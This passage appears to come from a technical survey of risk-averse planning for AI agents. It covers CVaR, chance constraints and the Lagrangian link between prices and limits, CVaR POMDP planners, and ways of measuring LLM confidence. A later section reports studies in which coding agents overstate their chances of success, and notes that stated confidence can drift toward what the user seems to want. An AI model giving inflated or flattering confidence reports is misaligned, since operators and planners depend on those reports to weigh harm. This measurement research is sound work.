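"Risk penalty" can mean a penalty on expected harm, an aversion to the worst outcomes, or a penalty on uncertainty itself. These three definitions can lead an agent to different actions.

A price on expected harm treats a plan that certainly does 5 units of harm the same as a plan with a one-in-twenty chance of doing 100. An operator who can absorb small losses but not a large one would want a measure that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, which statisticians call the tail. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is such a measure. It is the average loss in a chosen worst fraction α of outcomes, and its formal definition is

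CVaR_α(X) = min over w of [ w + E[max(X − w, 0)] / α ]

where X is the loss. For deletion at a belief of 18/19, the loss is 100 with probability 5.3% and otherwise 0. The worst tenth of outcomes consists of that 5.3% and another 4.7% in which nothing goes wrong, so the average is 52.6. Every outcome in the worst twentieth is a wrong deletion, so the average there is 100. With α = 1, CVaR is the same as expected harm, 5.3.

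In this example, CVaR over the worst tenth is ten times the expected harm, so using it has the same effect as multiplying λ by ten. That ratio may not hold when plans can do harm of different sizes. The plan that is certain to do harm of 5 and the plan with a one-in-twenty chance of doing harm of 100 both have an expected harm of 5, but their CVaRs over the worst tenth are 5 and 50.

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction of outcomes, while CVaR is the average loss within that fraction. For the worst tenth, VaR is 0 here because the chance of a wrong deletion is below 10%. If the agent deletes two such records whose errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong deletion is 10.2%, so VaR jumps from 0 for each record alone to 100 for the pair. By contrast, CVaR is 52.6 for each record and 102.8 for the pair, slightly less than the sum.

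In *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) prefer CVaR to VaR partly because CVaR is a coherent risk measure, which means it meets four conditions. A plan that is never worse than another has no higher risk. Adding a fixed amount to every loss raises the risk by that amount. Doubling every loss doubles the risk. The risk of two losses together is at most the sum of their separate risks.

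Exponential utility is an older way to express aversion to bad tails. It replaces the expected harm with

(1/θ) × log E[exp(θH)]

where H is now the harm that actually occurs and θ sets how strongly large harms count. As θ approaches zero this becomes the expected harm, and as θ grows it approaches the worst possible harm. For deletion at 18/19 it is 8.7 with θ = 0.01, 43.4 with θ = 0.05 and 70.6 with θ = 0.1. It takes every outcome into account without a cut-off between the tail and the rest, and for independent harms it adds up neatly. But θ depends on the units. An operator who switches from dollars to cents without dividing θ by a hundred makes the agent far more cautious by accident.

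A few planners measure risk by variance. *Risk-aware Planning in BDI Agents* (Killough, Bauters and colleagues, 2016) describes risk as the possibility of getting less than the expected reward, and computes it as the variance of an action's rewards. In one example, an action gives a reward of 15 with probability 0.5, 8 with probability 0.4 and −10 with probability 0.1, so its average reward is 9.7 and its variance is 54. Variance also counts outcomes that are better than expected, so the planner could treat a plan as riskier when the only change is a small added chance of a large gain.

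A penalty on uncertainty itself applies even where a mistake would do no lasting harm. One version subtracts a multiple of the belief's entropy, which is 1 bit when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when the agent is certain. At a probability of 18/19, the entropy is 0.30 bits. Suppose a second record is equally likely to be stale or live but has a full backup. An entropy penalty would weigh more than three times as heavily against deleting this record as against deleting the first, even though the operator could restore it in a minute. The agent would also run checks on it that protect nobody. And if the agent is wrongly certain that a record is stale, the penalty is zero.

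Such a penalty can still be a reasonable precaution when the designer doesn't trust the harm estimates. An agent with little information about a record may also have little information about what deleting it would do. In that case, it is better to include the unknown consequences in the hidden state, so that the penalty applies only where missing information could lead to harm.

### Prices and limits

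An operator may find it easier to name a limit than a price. The agent then maximises B(π) among plans whose expected harm H(π) is no more than a risk budget h. The Lagrangian connects this problem to the penalised one:

L(π, λ) = B(π) − λ × (H(π) − h)

For a fixed λ, the term λh is the same for every plan, so the plan that maximises L also maximises the penalised score. Suppose a plan has the highest penalised score for some λ, and call its harm H*. No plan with harm at or below H* can have more benefit, because it would then have a higher score. Every plan that a penalty selects is therefore also the best plan under a budget equal to its own harm. In the deletion scenario, any λ between 0.46 and 7.15 leads to the same plan as a budget of 1.05.

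The reverse does not always hold. Suppose an agent can choose among three plans with the following benefit and harm:

| Plan | Benefit | Harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious | 10 | 10 | 10 − 10λ |
| Moderate | 5 | 6 | 5 − 6λ |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three options are on the benefit-harm frontier, because none offers more benefit than another without more harm. But the moderate plan beats the ambitious one only if λ is above 1.25, and beats doing nothing only if λ is below 0.83. No λ satisfies both conditions, so an operator can't get the agent to choose the moderate plan by adjusting λ. The agent takes the ambitious plan when λ is just below 1 and does nothing when λ is just above 1.

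A limit of 6 on expected harm selects the moderate plan if the agent must commit to one of the three. If the agent may randomise, it can do better by following the ambitious plan with probability 0.6 and otherwise doing nothing. The expected benefit and expected harm of this mixture are both 6, so its benefit is 1 higher than the moderate plan's for the same harm. When randomising is allowed, a penalty with λ = 1 makes the ambitious plan and doing nothing equally good, and the harm limit determines the probability of each.

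The mixture is easier to accept when the agent applies it many times. Over thousands of records, a 60/40 rule means treating 60% of them one way, and the total harm will be close to the limit. For a single irreversible action, a random draw decides whether the agent follows a plan with a harm of 10, well above the limit, which would be hard to justify to whoever bore the harm. If the penalty grows faster than harm, the agent can choose the moderate plan without a limit. For example, subtracting 0.1 × H² gives scores of 0, 1.4 and 0. However, squared totals don't add up over steps, so the ordinary Bellman equation no longer applies.

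A chance constraint limits the probability of harm instead of its amount. If the operator allows at most a 2% chance of deleting a live record, the agent cannot delete immediately, which carries a 5.3% chance, but it can check first and delete only on confirmation, which carries a 1.1% chance. Someone must first decide which outcomes count as harmful, and the constraint treats them all alike, so losing a newsletter preference counts as much as losing a medical history. In the paper on accelerated policy evaluation, Pariente and Indelman call chance constraints and CVaR complementary. Chance constraints suit tasks with regions the agent must avoid, while CVaR suits tasks such as trading, where no state is forbidden but large losses matter.

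### One step or a whole task

A penalty on expected harm can use the same rate for a single step as for a whole task, because expected harms add up across steps. A limit on the probability of harm does not carry over from step to task in this way. An agent that accepts a 1% chance of harm at each of 20 independent steps has a 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18.2% chance of doing harm during the task. To keep the total at 1%, the operator would have to allow only about 0.05% per step.

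An agent that looks only at the risk of its next step can also miss the danger that step leads to. Killough and colleagues compare joining the army with becoming an accountant. Applying for either job carries almost no risk, but the army is more dangerous later. Their planner therefore adds the risk of later actions to that of the current one, assuming that the agent will always take the least risky action available. They acknowledge that the agent may take riskier actions, in which case the planner's risk estimate is too low.

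*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) shows how to divide one risk budget among several agents that handle parts of a task in turn. It uses the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances. If the operator allows a 10% chance that any agent exceeds a given loss, the algorithm can divide that 10% among the agents and searches for the split that minimizes the guaranteed loss. In a test with eight navigation agents, it gave one agent 2.3 percentage points and another none, whereas an equal split would have given budget to agents that didn't need it.

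The union bound holds whether or not the failures are independent, but it is too conservative when they tend to happen together. Shabadi and Alur prove that, for independent losses and a 10% budget, the algorithm's estimate targets the 90th percentile of the best sequence's loss and, with enough data, is at most the 90.5th. In simulations with artificially correlated losses, the estimates remained reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5 but broke down at full correlation. Their main tests used control programs trained by reinforcement learning, not LLM agents. Shabadi and Alur note that an LLM agent may not have a well-defined loss, so a person or another model would have to judge its behaviour, at some expense and with errors.

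Correlation between errors also affects which measure of risk an operator should use. Suppose an agent deletes 20 records, each with a 1% chance of being live, and each wrong deletion does harm of 100. The expected harm is 20 whether or not the errors are correlated. If they are independent, the chance of any harm is 18.2%, and when there is harm, the agent has usually lost only one record. If all the errors come from one lagging copy of the database, there might be a 1% chance that all 20 records are live, and the harm would then be 2,000. Under a chance constraint, the shared fault counts as safer, because 1% is less than 18.2%. But CVaR over the worst hundredth of outcomes is about 210 with independent errors and 2,000 with the shared fault. An operator who fears losing many records at once should therefore use a measure of the tail of total harm, such as CVaR, and not just the chance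 of any harm.

### Planning with CVaR

CVaR of a task's total cost is the most direct measure of that tail, but it is hard to plan with because the planner has to track the whole distribution of costs, whereas the ordinary Bellman equation uses only the expected value of each future belief. The paper on accelerated policy evaluation reduces the work by using a simpler model to compute upper and lower bounds on a plan's CVaR, then discarding actions that the bounds show to be worse.

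Two other papers from 2026 by the same researchers, Pariente and Indelman of the Technion in Israel, change the objective so that step-by-step planning works again. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, apply CVaR to the agent's next belief. They work with costs, so lower values are better:

V(b) = minₐ [ c(b, a) + γ × CVaR_α(V(b′)) ]

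Here c(b, a) is the expected immediate cost under the current belief and b′ is the next belief, which depends on the output the agent will read. Instead of averaging over all possible next beliefs, the planner averages over the worst fraction α, and does so again at every later step. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, leave the future as an ordinary average and apply CVaR to the hidden state at the current step:

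V(b) = minₐ [ CVaR_α(c(s, a)) + γ × E[V(b′)] ]

The difference changes the agent's choice in the deletion scenario. This example uses λ = 1 and α = 0.1, has no discounting, and counts a benefit as a negative cost. An ordinary planner checks first, because checking scores 6.47 and deleting at once scores 4.21. The check returns "live" with a probability of 13.7%, so under iterated CVaR the worst tenth of next beliefs all follow that output. After a "live" result, the agent would leave the record alone, so the planner values the check at −1, the cost of the call. Deletion still scores 4.21, because its harm enters only through the expected immediate cost. The iterated planner's aversion to risk therefore makes it skip the check and delete at once.

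This result depends on when the model counts the harm. If the model counted it one step later, when a complaint revealed that the record was live, iterated CVaR would take it into account. Pariente and Indelman identify the same gap in their paper on the immediate cost. They note that the iterated method still averages over the current belief, and that this averaging can hide a dangerous state.

With CVaR of the immediate cost, the agent does not delete after one "stale" report, because the worst tenth of outcomes for deletion has an average cost of 47.9. A second "stale" report lowers that average to 3.4, which is still a net cost, and a third lowers it to −7.0, a net gain. An agent that can run two further checks would therefore run both and delete only if both returned "stale".

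### What the CVaR planners achieved

The guarantees on estimation error also differ. For iterated CVaR, the error bound gains a factor of 1/α with each further planning step. With α = 0.1, the sum containing these factors is 123 for three steps, compared with 6 for an ordinary planner. For ten steps it is about 1.2 billion, compared with 55, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. For CVaR of the immediate cost, the error from sampling future beliefs doesn't depend on α, and the error from representing the belief with particles contains 1/α only once. The proofs in both papers cover algorithms that evaluate a given plan or sample futures evenly, but not the faster tree-search planners that the researchers tested.

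The iterated CVaR paper reports 200 runs of each planner on each of two simulated tasks, a pursuit game and navigation with poor position sensing. Compared with the ordinary versions of POMCPOW and PFT-DPW, another tree-search planner, the iterated versions lowered iterated CVaR by 17% and 37% respectively in the pursuit game, and by 35% and 51% in navigation. These figures show that the planners improve the quantity they are designed to improve, but not how many accidents they prevent. The paper estimates that quantity from five sampled futures at each step, so the "worst tenth" is just the worst of the five. The paper also notes that one of its algorithms, which searches all actions exhaustively, suits only short tasks with a moderate number of actions.

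The paper on the immediate cost counts dangerous events too. It compares ordinary, iterated and immediate-cost planners on four simulated tasks, with 500 runs of each and α = 0.1. The results for the planners based on POMCPOW were:

| Task | Dangerous events per run: ordinary | Iterated CVaR | CVaR of immediate cost | Runs that reached the goal, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation with poor position sensing | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
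| Pushing an object past an obstacle | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 | 64%, 71%, 33% |
| Pursuit with danger zones | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Pac-Man with two ghosts | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 | no goal state |

In the pursuit task, each step in a danger zone gives a reward of 10 with 90% probability and a loss of 90 with 10% probability. The average is zero, so an ordinary planner gains nothing by staying away, while both CVaR planners almost never enter. In the navigation task, avoiding danger also improved the average result. The pushing task involves a trade-off because the object has to pass close to the obstacle. Planning with CVaR of the immediate cost reduced collisions by about 40%, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell by about half. Pariente and Indelman attribute this to the choice of α, not to a failure of the planner. On the same task, the iterated planner had fewer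 collisions than the ordinary planner and reached the goal slightly more often.

Several features of the tests favour the new method. The researchers tuned every planner to minimise the CVaR of immediate costs and used that as the main score, and each planner computed its score from its own belief. The counts of dangerous events are better evidence because they don't depend on that belief. The penalties in all four tasks were also partly random, so even an agent that knew its exact position would have faced risk. The gains therefore can't come only from better handling of hidden states. The paper claims that its planners had the best CVaR of total return in every environment, but in its results the iterated version of POMCPOW did better in three of the four, though only by a tiny margin in one.

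Pariente and Indelman acknowledge that controlling the tail of the cost at each step does not control the tail of the total cost. The method may underestimate the risk of the whole task when costs at different steps tend to be high together, as they would if a status tool stayed stuck through 20 deletions. Neither paper tested an LLM agent, and all the planners had a simulator of their task. A developer would have to build such a simulator before using these planners with a real set of tools.

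### Harms without a common scale

Using a single λ requires measuring every harm on one scale. It is not obvious how to weigh a lost customer record against a leaked medical file or a payment to the wrong person, and some people think that certain harms should not be traded for any benefit.

The usual reply is that any agent that acts under uncertainty weighs benefit against harm at some rate, even if nobody wrote that rate down. If it deletes at odds of 81 to 1 but not at 18 to 1, then with the benefit and harm used here it behaves as if λ were between 1.8 and 8.1. Stating λ at least allows people to object to it. Pariente and Indelman add that a robot has to handle fuel, obstacles and other constraints together, and that a combined score is a principled way to do so.

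Choices reveal trade-offs, but one number may not describe them well. An operator can set a separate limit for each kind of harm without choosing an exchange rate between a leaked file and a lost record. Each limit still implies how much benefit the operator will give up to avoid that harm, and a limit of zero would forbid nearly every action. Killough and colleagues delay combining reward and risk. Their planner returns a list of actions with both figures, and the agent removes any action that is worse than another on both. In one example, it drops an action with an average reward of 20 and a variance of 9,600 because another offers 25 with a variance of 5,625. A safer action with a reward of 12.5 and a variance of about 4,200 stays on the list. A person could choose between the remaining two without setting a λ, but couldn't do this for an agent that makes thousands of such choices a day.

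The designer also has to choose which outcome counts as zero harm. In the deletion example, leaving a record alone counts as harmless. If a privacy law required the company to erase old records, leaving one in place would also do harm, and a larger λ could push the agent towards deletion.

### When the belief is wrong

An error in the belief carries over into the penalty. The agent in the previous section that put the chance of a live record at 1.2% instead of 7.2% would compute a penalty one sixth of the correct size. It would also accept an action that violates a 2% chance constraint, because its estimate is below the limit while the correct figure is well above it.

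Raising λ sixfold would correct this case, but the same λ would be too high for every record on which the belief was accurate.

CVaR protects more systematically against errors in the agent's belief. By a standard result, it equals the highest expected loss under any distribution that raises the probability of each outcome by a factor of at most 1/α. The figure of 52.6 for deletion at 18/19 is therefore the expected harm if a live record were ten times as likely as the agent believes, so CVaR over the worst tenth would have allowed for the sixfold error. The drawback is that the agent gives up benefit by acting as if its belief were badly wrong even when it is right. Neither a larger λ nor a smaller α helps against a harm that the belief leaves out.

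### Who should choose λ

An agent's actions often benefit some people and harm others. In the deletion scenario, the operator gets a tidier database and the customer loses the record, so if the operator alone sets λ, it has a reason to set it low. A developer who sets one value for all users can't know how much damage a deletion would do at each company. The developer or a regulator could set a minimum and let operators choose a value above it.

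The person choosing λ may find it hard to interpret, but can say how sure the agent should be before it deletes. Deletion is worthwhile when the odds exceed 10λ to 1, so an answer of 99% corresponds to λ = 9.9. If the person's answers for other actions imply very different values of λ, either the harm estimates are wrong or the person does not accept a single scale.

Killough and colleagues let the agent adjust its aversion to risk according to its beliefs and resources. In their example, robots cross bridges one after another to prevent a reactor meltdown, and become more careful as fewer robots remain. They report that an agent with adjustable aversion succeeded more often than one that ignored risk, and earned more than one with fixed aversion. This makes sense when the resources at stake are the agent's own robots. It has a weakness when a customer's data is at stake, because one mistaken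 belief could lower both the estimated chance of harm and the weight the agent gives that harm.

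## Measurements of how well models state their confidence

A planner that weighs benefit against harm needs probabilities, and an LLM agent's most convenient source of them is the model itself. Most methods for getting confidence scores from a model come from research on single questions and answers. Studies from 2026 found that these scores are usually far too high when an agent works through a task with tools. Developers can correct the average score fairly easily, but making the scores separate right answers from wrong ones is much harder.

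### How each measure works

The simplest confidence score multiplies the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 give a score of 0.684. Longer answers get lower products, so a common correction takes the geometric mean instead, here 0.88. Both scores measure how predictable the text is, not whether it is true. Lin and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which divide the probability among three wordings of one answer, so the score for any one wording can understate the model's confidence in that answer. Tool outputs can make the score too high, because a model that copies the word "stale" from a tool's reply may give that word a probability near 1 even if the tool is wrong.

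A developer can avoid the problem of wording by showing the model the question and its proposed answer, asking whether the answer is true, and reading the probability of the token "True". Kadavath and colleagues used this measure, known as P(True), in 2022 and found that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions with suitable prompts. But because the model is judging its own answer, the false assumption that led to a wrong answer can also raise P(True).

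A developer can also ask the model to state its confidence directly, as a number or in words. For example, *Agent-BRACE* has a model attach verbal labels of certainty to its beliefs. This takes little extra work and doesn't require access to token probabilities, which many commercial services hide. However, models tend to state high, round numbers, and Lin and colleagues cite evidence that these statements can shift towards what the other party seems to want. A stated confidence is also generated text, so it may not reflect the process that produced the answer.

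Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and use the share of the most common answer as the confidence score. The answers can differ because models usually pick tokens partly at random. If eight of ten samples are "stale", the confidence is 0.8. This method can't detect an error that every sample shares. In the deletion scenario, 5.3% of the records that the status tool reports as stale are live. If all ten samples rely on the same tool reply, they will agree on these records too. Taking more samples would not help, because only information from outside the samples can expose the error.

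Semantic entropy applies sampling to meanings. The developer draws several answers and uses a second model to test whether each pair of answers implies each other. Answers that do go into one group. The score is the entropy over the groups:

H = −Σ p(g) × log₂ p(g)

where p(g) is the share of samples in group g. Suppose six of ten answers mean "stale", three mean "live" and one means "cannot tell". The entropy is then 1.30 bits. If all ten had different wordings and the developer compared only the text, it would be 3.32 bits. Zero entropy means that the samples agree, so this measure misses shared errors as well. It is also hard to apply to actions. Lin and colleagues point out that two different database queries may return the same result, while two identical calls may have different effects if the database has changed in between.

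A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether the model's answer is right. The developer trains it on the activations behind answers already known to be right or wrong, then runs it on new answers. Some studies have found signs of an error in the activations when the answer itself showed none. A probe takes little enough compute to run at every step, but it requires access to the model's internals. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions can predict which actions are correct in long tasks with tools.

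Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a score. Suppose a developer has 99 records, each known to be live or stale, and wants sets that contain the true status at least 90% of the time. For each record, the developer computes one minus the probability that the model gave to the true status, then takes the 90th smallest of these values as a threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, the set for a new record includes every status with a probability of at least 0.3. A record with probabilities of 0.85 for stale and 0.15 for live gets a set containing only "stale", while one with 0.6 and 0.4 gets a set containing both.

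The 90% guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but it is an average over all records. If 80% of the records are stale, the sets could contain the true label for every stale record but only half of the live ones, and still meet the guarantee. The other half of the live records would get the set "stale", which is the error that leads to a wrong deletion.

The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the known records and the new one are equally likely to occur in any order. This assumption fails when an agent's actions change what it sees later, or when a tool changes after the developer sets the threshold. Lin and colleagues describe extensions that allow limited departures from exchangeability, but standard conformal methods do not directly cover tasks in which each step depends on the whole history.

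### Scoring stated probabilities

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort predictions into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. Suppose an agent gives ten records a 0.9 chance of being stale and seven of them are, then gives another ten a 0.6 chance and five are. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so the ECE is 0.15.

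The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the record is stale and 0 if it is live. For the first ten records, the squared differences are 0.01 seven times and 0.81 three times. For the other ten, they are 0.16 five times and 0.36 five times. The average over all twenty is 0.255.

Neither figure directly measures whether confidence separates right from wrong. For that, researchers use AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The example gives these results:

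| Stated chance of being stale | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for ten records, 0.6 for the others | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 and 0.5, after recalibration | 0 | 0.230 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 for every record | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Recalibration removes all of the calibration error without changing the AUROC, because the records stay in the same order. The forecast of 0.6 for every record gives no information about any individual record, but it has a better Brier score than the original, overconfident forecast. The Brier score equals a penalty for miscalibration (0.025 for the original forecast), minus a reward for separating stale records from the rest (0.010), plus a term that depends only on the share of stale records (0.240).

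The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the researcher groups predictions into bins, and Lin and colleagues note that a different choice of bins can change which method ranks best. Also, if an agent fails more often on long tasks, any score that falls with task length will appear to predict failure, even if it contains no information beyond length.

### What a small error costs a planner

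Suppose an agent states a 0.99 chance that each record is stale when the correct probability is 0.95. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is only 0.04, and its Brier score is 0.0491, about 3% worse than the 0.0475 it would get by stating the correct probability. But the agent puts the chance of deleting a live record at 1% when it is 5%, so it underestimates the expected harm by a factor of five.

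With the earlier benefit of 10 and harm of 100, deletion is worthwhile when the odds that it is safe exceed 10λ to 1. At a probability of 0.99 the odds are 99 to 1, so the agent deletes for any λ below 9.9. At 0.95 they are 19 to 1, and deletion is worthwhile only for λ below 1.9. If the operator has set λ to 5 and the agent estimates the probability at 0.99 when it is actually 0.95, the agent expects a score of 4.9 from each deletion, but the true expected score is −15.5.

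The same four-point error matters much less in the middle of the scale. An agent that states 0.55 where 0.51 is correct underestimates the harm by 8%. The ECE counts both errors equally. A developer who cares about rare harms could use the logarithmic score, which averages the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave to the actual outcome. This score is 21% worse for the agent that states 0.99 than for one that states the correct 0.95, because it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

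### From confidence in an answer to a belief

A model's confidence in its answer differs from a belief about the world. The model may be 99% sure, and correct, that the status tool returned "stale", while the record itself is much less likely to be stale. *DualStake* (2026) addresses part of this difference by training research agents to state separate confidence figures for the evidence and the answer.

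Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, proposes a way to turn a model's stated probabilities into a belief. The model reads the evidence and gives a probability q(s) for each hidden state s. A separate program then combines these with the predicted belief b̄(s):

b′(s) ∝ q(s)^η × b̄(s)

The exponent η sets how much weight the program gives the model's stated probabilities, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (used in full). Dixon applies the method to financial markets, where the hidden states are conditions such as "neutral" and "crisis".

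This update treats q as an observation model, which is correct only if the model gives every state the same prior probability. Suppose instead that 80% of the records are stale, and that the model uses this prior and correctly gives a probability of 18/19 that a record is stale after one "stale" report. With η = 1, the program counts the prior twice, because it multiplies the model's odds of 18 to 1 by the prior odds of 4 to 1 and gets 72 to 1. With η = 0.5 it gets 17 to 1, which is nearly right, but only by luck. After a "live" report, the model would correctly give a probability of one third that the record is stale, and the same η would raise this to 0.74. A better correction is to divide the model's odds by the prior odds it used, but the developer often won't know what these were.

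### From single steps to a whole task

Confidence in a single step also differs from the chance that the whole task succeeds. If each step independently has a 99% chance of success, a task that needs all 100 steps to succeed has a 37% chance.

Independence rarely holds, because each step builds on earlier ones. Lin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a two-step task in which a single coin toss determines both outcomes. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each, and the product is 0.25. If both steps succeed on heads, the task really succeeds with probability 0.5. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it never succeeds. For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the correct formula is

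P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes. For longer tasks, the agent can multiply the chance that each step succeeds given that every earlier step succeeded. This product is exact, but the probabilities in it are hard to estimate. With a 5% failure rate per step, only about 36 of 100 recorded runs will still be free of errors after 20 steps. The calculation also doesn't apply to an agent that can repair a failed step.

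Lin and colleagues measured the dependence between steps in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For both models they tested, successes tended to cluster in some runs and failures in others, so multiplying the average success rates of the steps underestimated the chance of an error-free run. In chains of questions without a simulated environment, they found a small correlation in only one of four conditions. Overconfidence at single steps raises the estimate, so the two errors can partly cancel, and a plausible estimate doesn't show that either the step confidences or the assumption of independence is right.

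Several methods try to carry uncertainty forward explicitly. Mao (2026), in *When Does an Agent Know It Is Lost?*, a thesis proposal, describes two of them. SAUP uses a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen condition from a sequence of signals, and UProp divides the uncertainty at each step into a part that arises there and a part inherited from earlier steps. Mao proposes a formula that also takes the tool's last reply into account:

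cₜ = δ × rₜ + (1 − δ) × cₜ₋₁ × γₜ₋₁

Here rₜ is the confidence computed from the model's tokens at the current step, cₜ₋₁ is the confidence carried over from the previous step, and δ sets the balance between them. The factor γₜ₋₁ is the probability the model had assigned to the kind of reply the tool returned, such as a success, an error or a timeout. With δ = 0.5 and both confidences at 0.9, the new confidence is 0.81 if the tool call succeeds and the model had assigned success a probability of 0.8. It is 0.47 if the call times out and the model had assigned a timeout a probability of 0.05.

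An unexpected error therefore correctly lowers the agent's confidence in later steps. But a status tool that reads an outdated copy still returns a normal reply, which counts as a success, so the formula does not detect the fault. Mao plans to test the method on two tool-use benchmarks, ToolBench and AgentBench.

### How overconfident coding agents are

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurements of confidence in a whole task. Three models at the frontier in early 2026 attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems that usually require changes to several files. For each task, a separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run it. The researchers collected estimates before, during and after the work, and also tested a version in which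 the reviewing agent first had to look for bugs.

| Model | Actual success | Overestimate in percentage points: before, after, after a search for bugs | AUROC, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 35, 39, 26 | 0.62, 0.58, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77, 55, 40 | 0.53, 0.51, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 37, 34, 20 | 0.64, 0.55, 0.64 |

All three models overestimated their success before and after the work, even when the reviewing agent had looked for bugs. Before starting, Gemini predicted success 99% of the time on average. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

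Seeing the finished work did not help the agents judge it. For all three models, the AUROC was slightly lower after the work than before it, though with 100 tasks no difference was statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success before the work because it did not know the exact name of a browser setting, and an 82% chance after reading a patch that looked sound but failed.

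The agents' confidence usually fell as they worked, whether or not the task was going well. Claude's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters, while the true success rate was 27%. For all three models, the average estimates for successful and failed tasks stayed within five percentage points of each other, so the decline doesn't appear to have been a response to evidence.

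Agreement between models was also poor evidence that they were correct. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the reviewing agents searched for bugs afterwards, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Different models can therefore make the same error, as repeated samples from one model can.

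The search for bugs more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered confidence by about the same amount on successful and failed tasks, so it didn't help tell them apart. For the other two models, it lowered confidence more on failed tasks, but the difference could be due to chance. The study covers only programming. Gemini succeeded on only 22 tasks, so the figures for separating success from failure are rough, but the overestimates are too large to be explained by the sample size.

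*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that stated confidence exceeded the actual success rate with all three prompting methods it compared, though the scores were still useful for ranking. The paper suggests that an agent tends to justify an action it has already committed to instead of criticising it. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

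### Search tools and code execution

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, asked whether the kind of tool affects calibration. They compared search with code execution using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with about three billion parameters. The model answered either without tools, with tools it had been told how to use, or with tools after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. The researchers then took the questions that the model got wrong in all three settings and averaged its stated confidence:

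| Tool and question set | No tool | Tool by prompting | Tool after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| Code, AIME 2024 | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while code execution made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the model may treat any results as support for its answer.

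The experiment does not isolate the effect of the tool, because the search questions were about facts, the code questions were about mathematics, and the training method was different for each. The model was also very confident in its wrong mathematical answers before it had any tool, so its confidence had more room to fall. Even after training with code, its average confidence in wrong answers was almost 0.9, so a fall in confidence does not by itself show that an agent that can run code is calibrated.

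Task difficulty may affect calibration as much as the kind of tool does. After Xuan and colleagues trained the code-using agent for calibration, its expected calibration error (ECE) on MATH-500 fell from 0.151 to 0.057. On the harder AIME problems, its ECE stayed above 0.5, which was higher than for their search agents.

A tool's type is also a poor guide to whether its data are current. The paper groups database queries with code execution as tools that give exact feedback. But a status tool that correctly queries an outdated copy returns an exact answer and no error message, so it can mislead an agent deciding whether to delete something, as a search can.

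### What recalibration achieves

The easiest correction is to adjust the scores after the model has produced them. Platt scaling uses cases with known outcomes to fit an S-shaped curve that converts each raw score into a probability. Kaddour and colleagues applied it to GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of finished work, and the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC was only 0.58, and Platt scaling cannot change it because a rising curve keeps the scores in the same order. A planner using the corrected scores would have the right average probability of success but little basis for choosing which patches to accept.

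Temperature scaling is simpler still, because it divides the log odds of every score by one number. A temperature of 1.5 turns 0.99 into 0.955, which would nearly correct the fivefold error in the deletion example. The right temperature varies, though. When Xuan and colleagues applied 1.5 to their small search agent on Natural Questions, the ECE fell only from 0.528 to 0.500.

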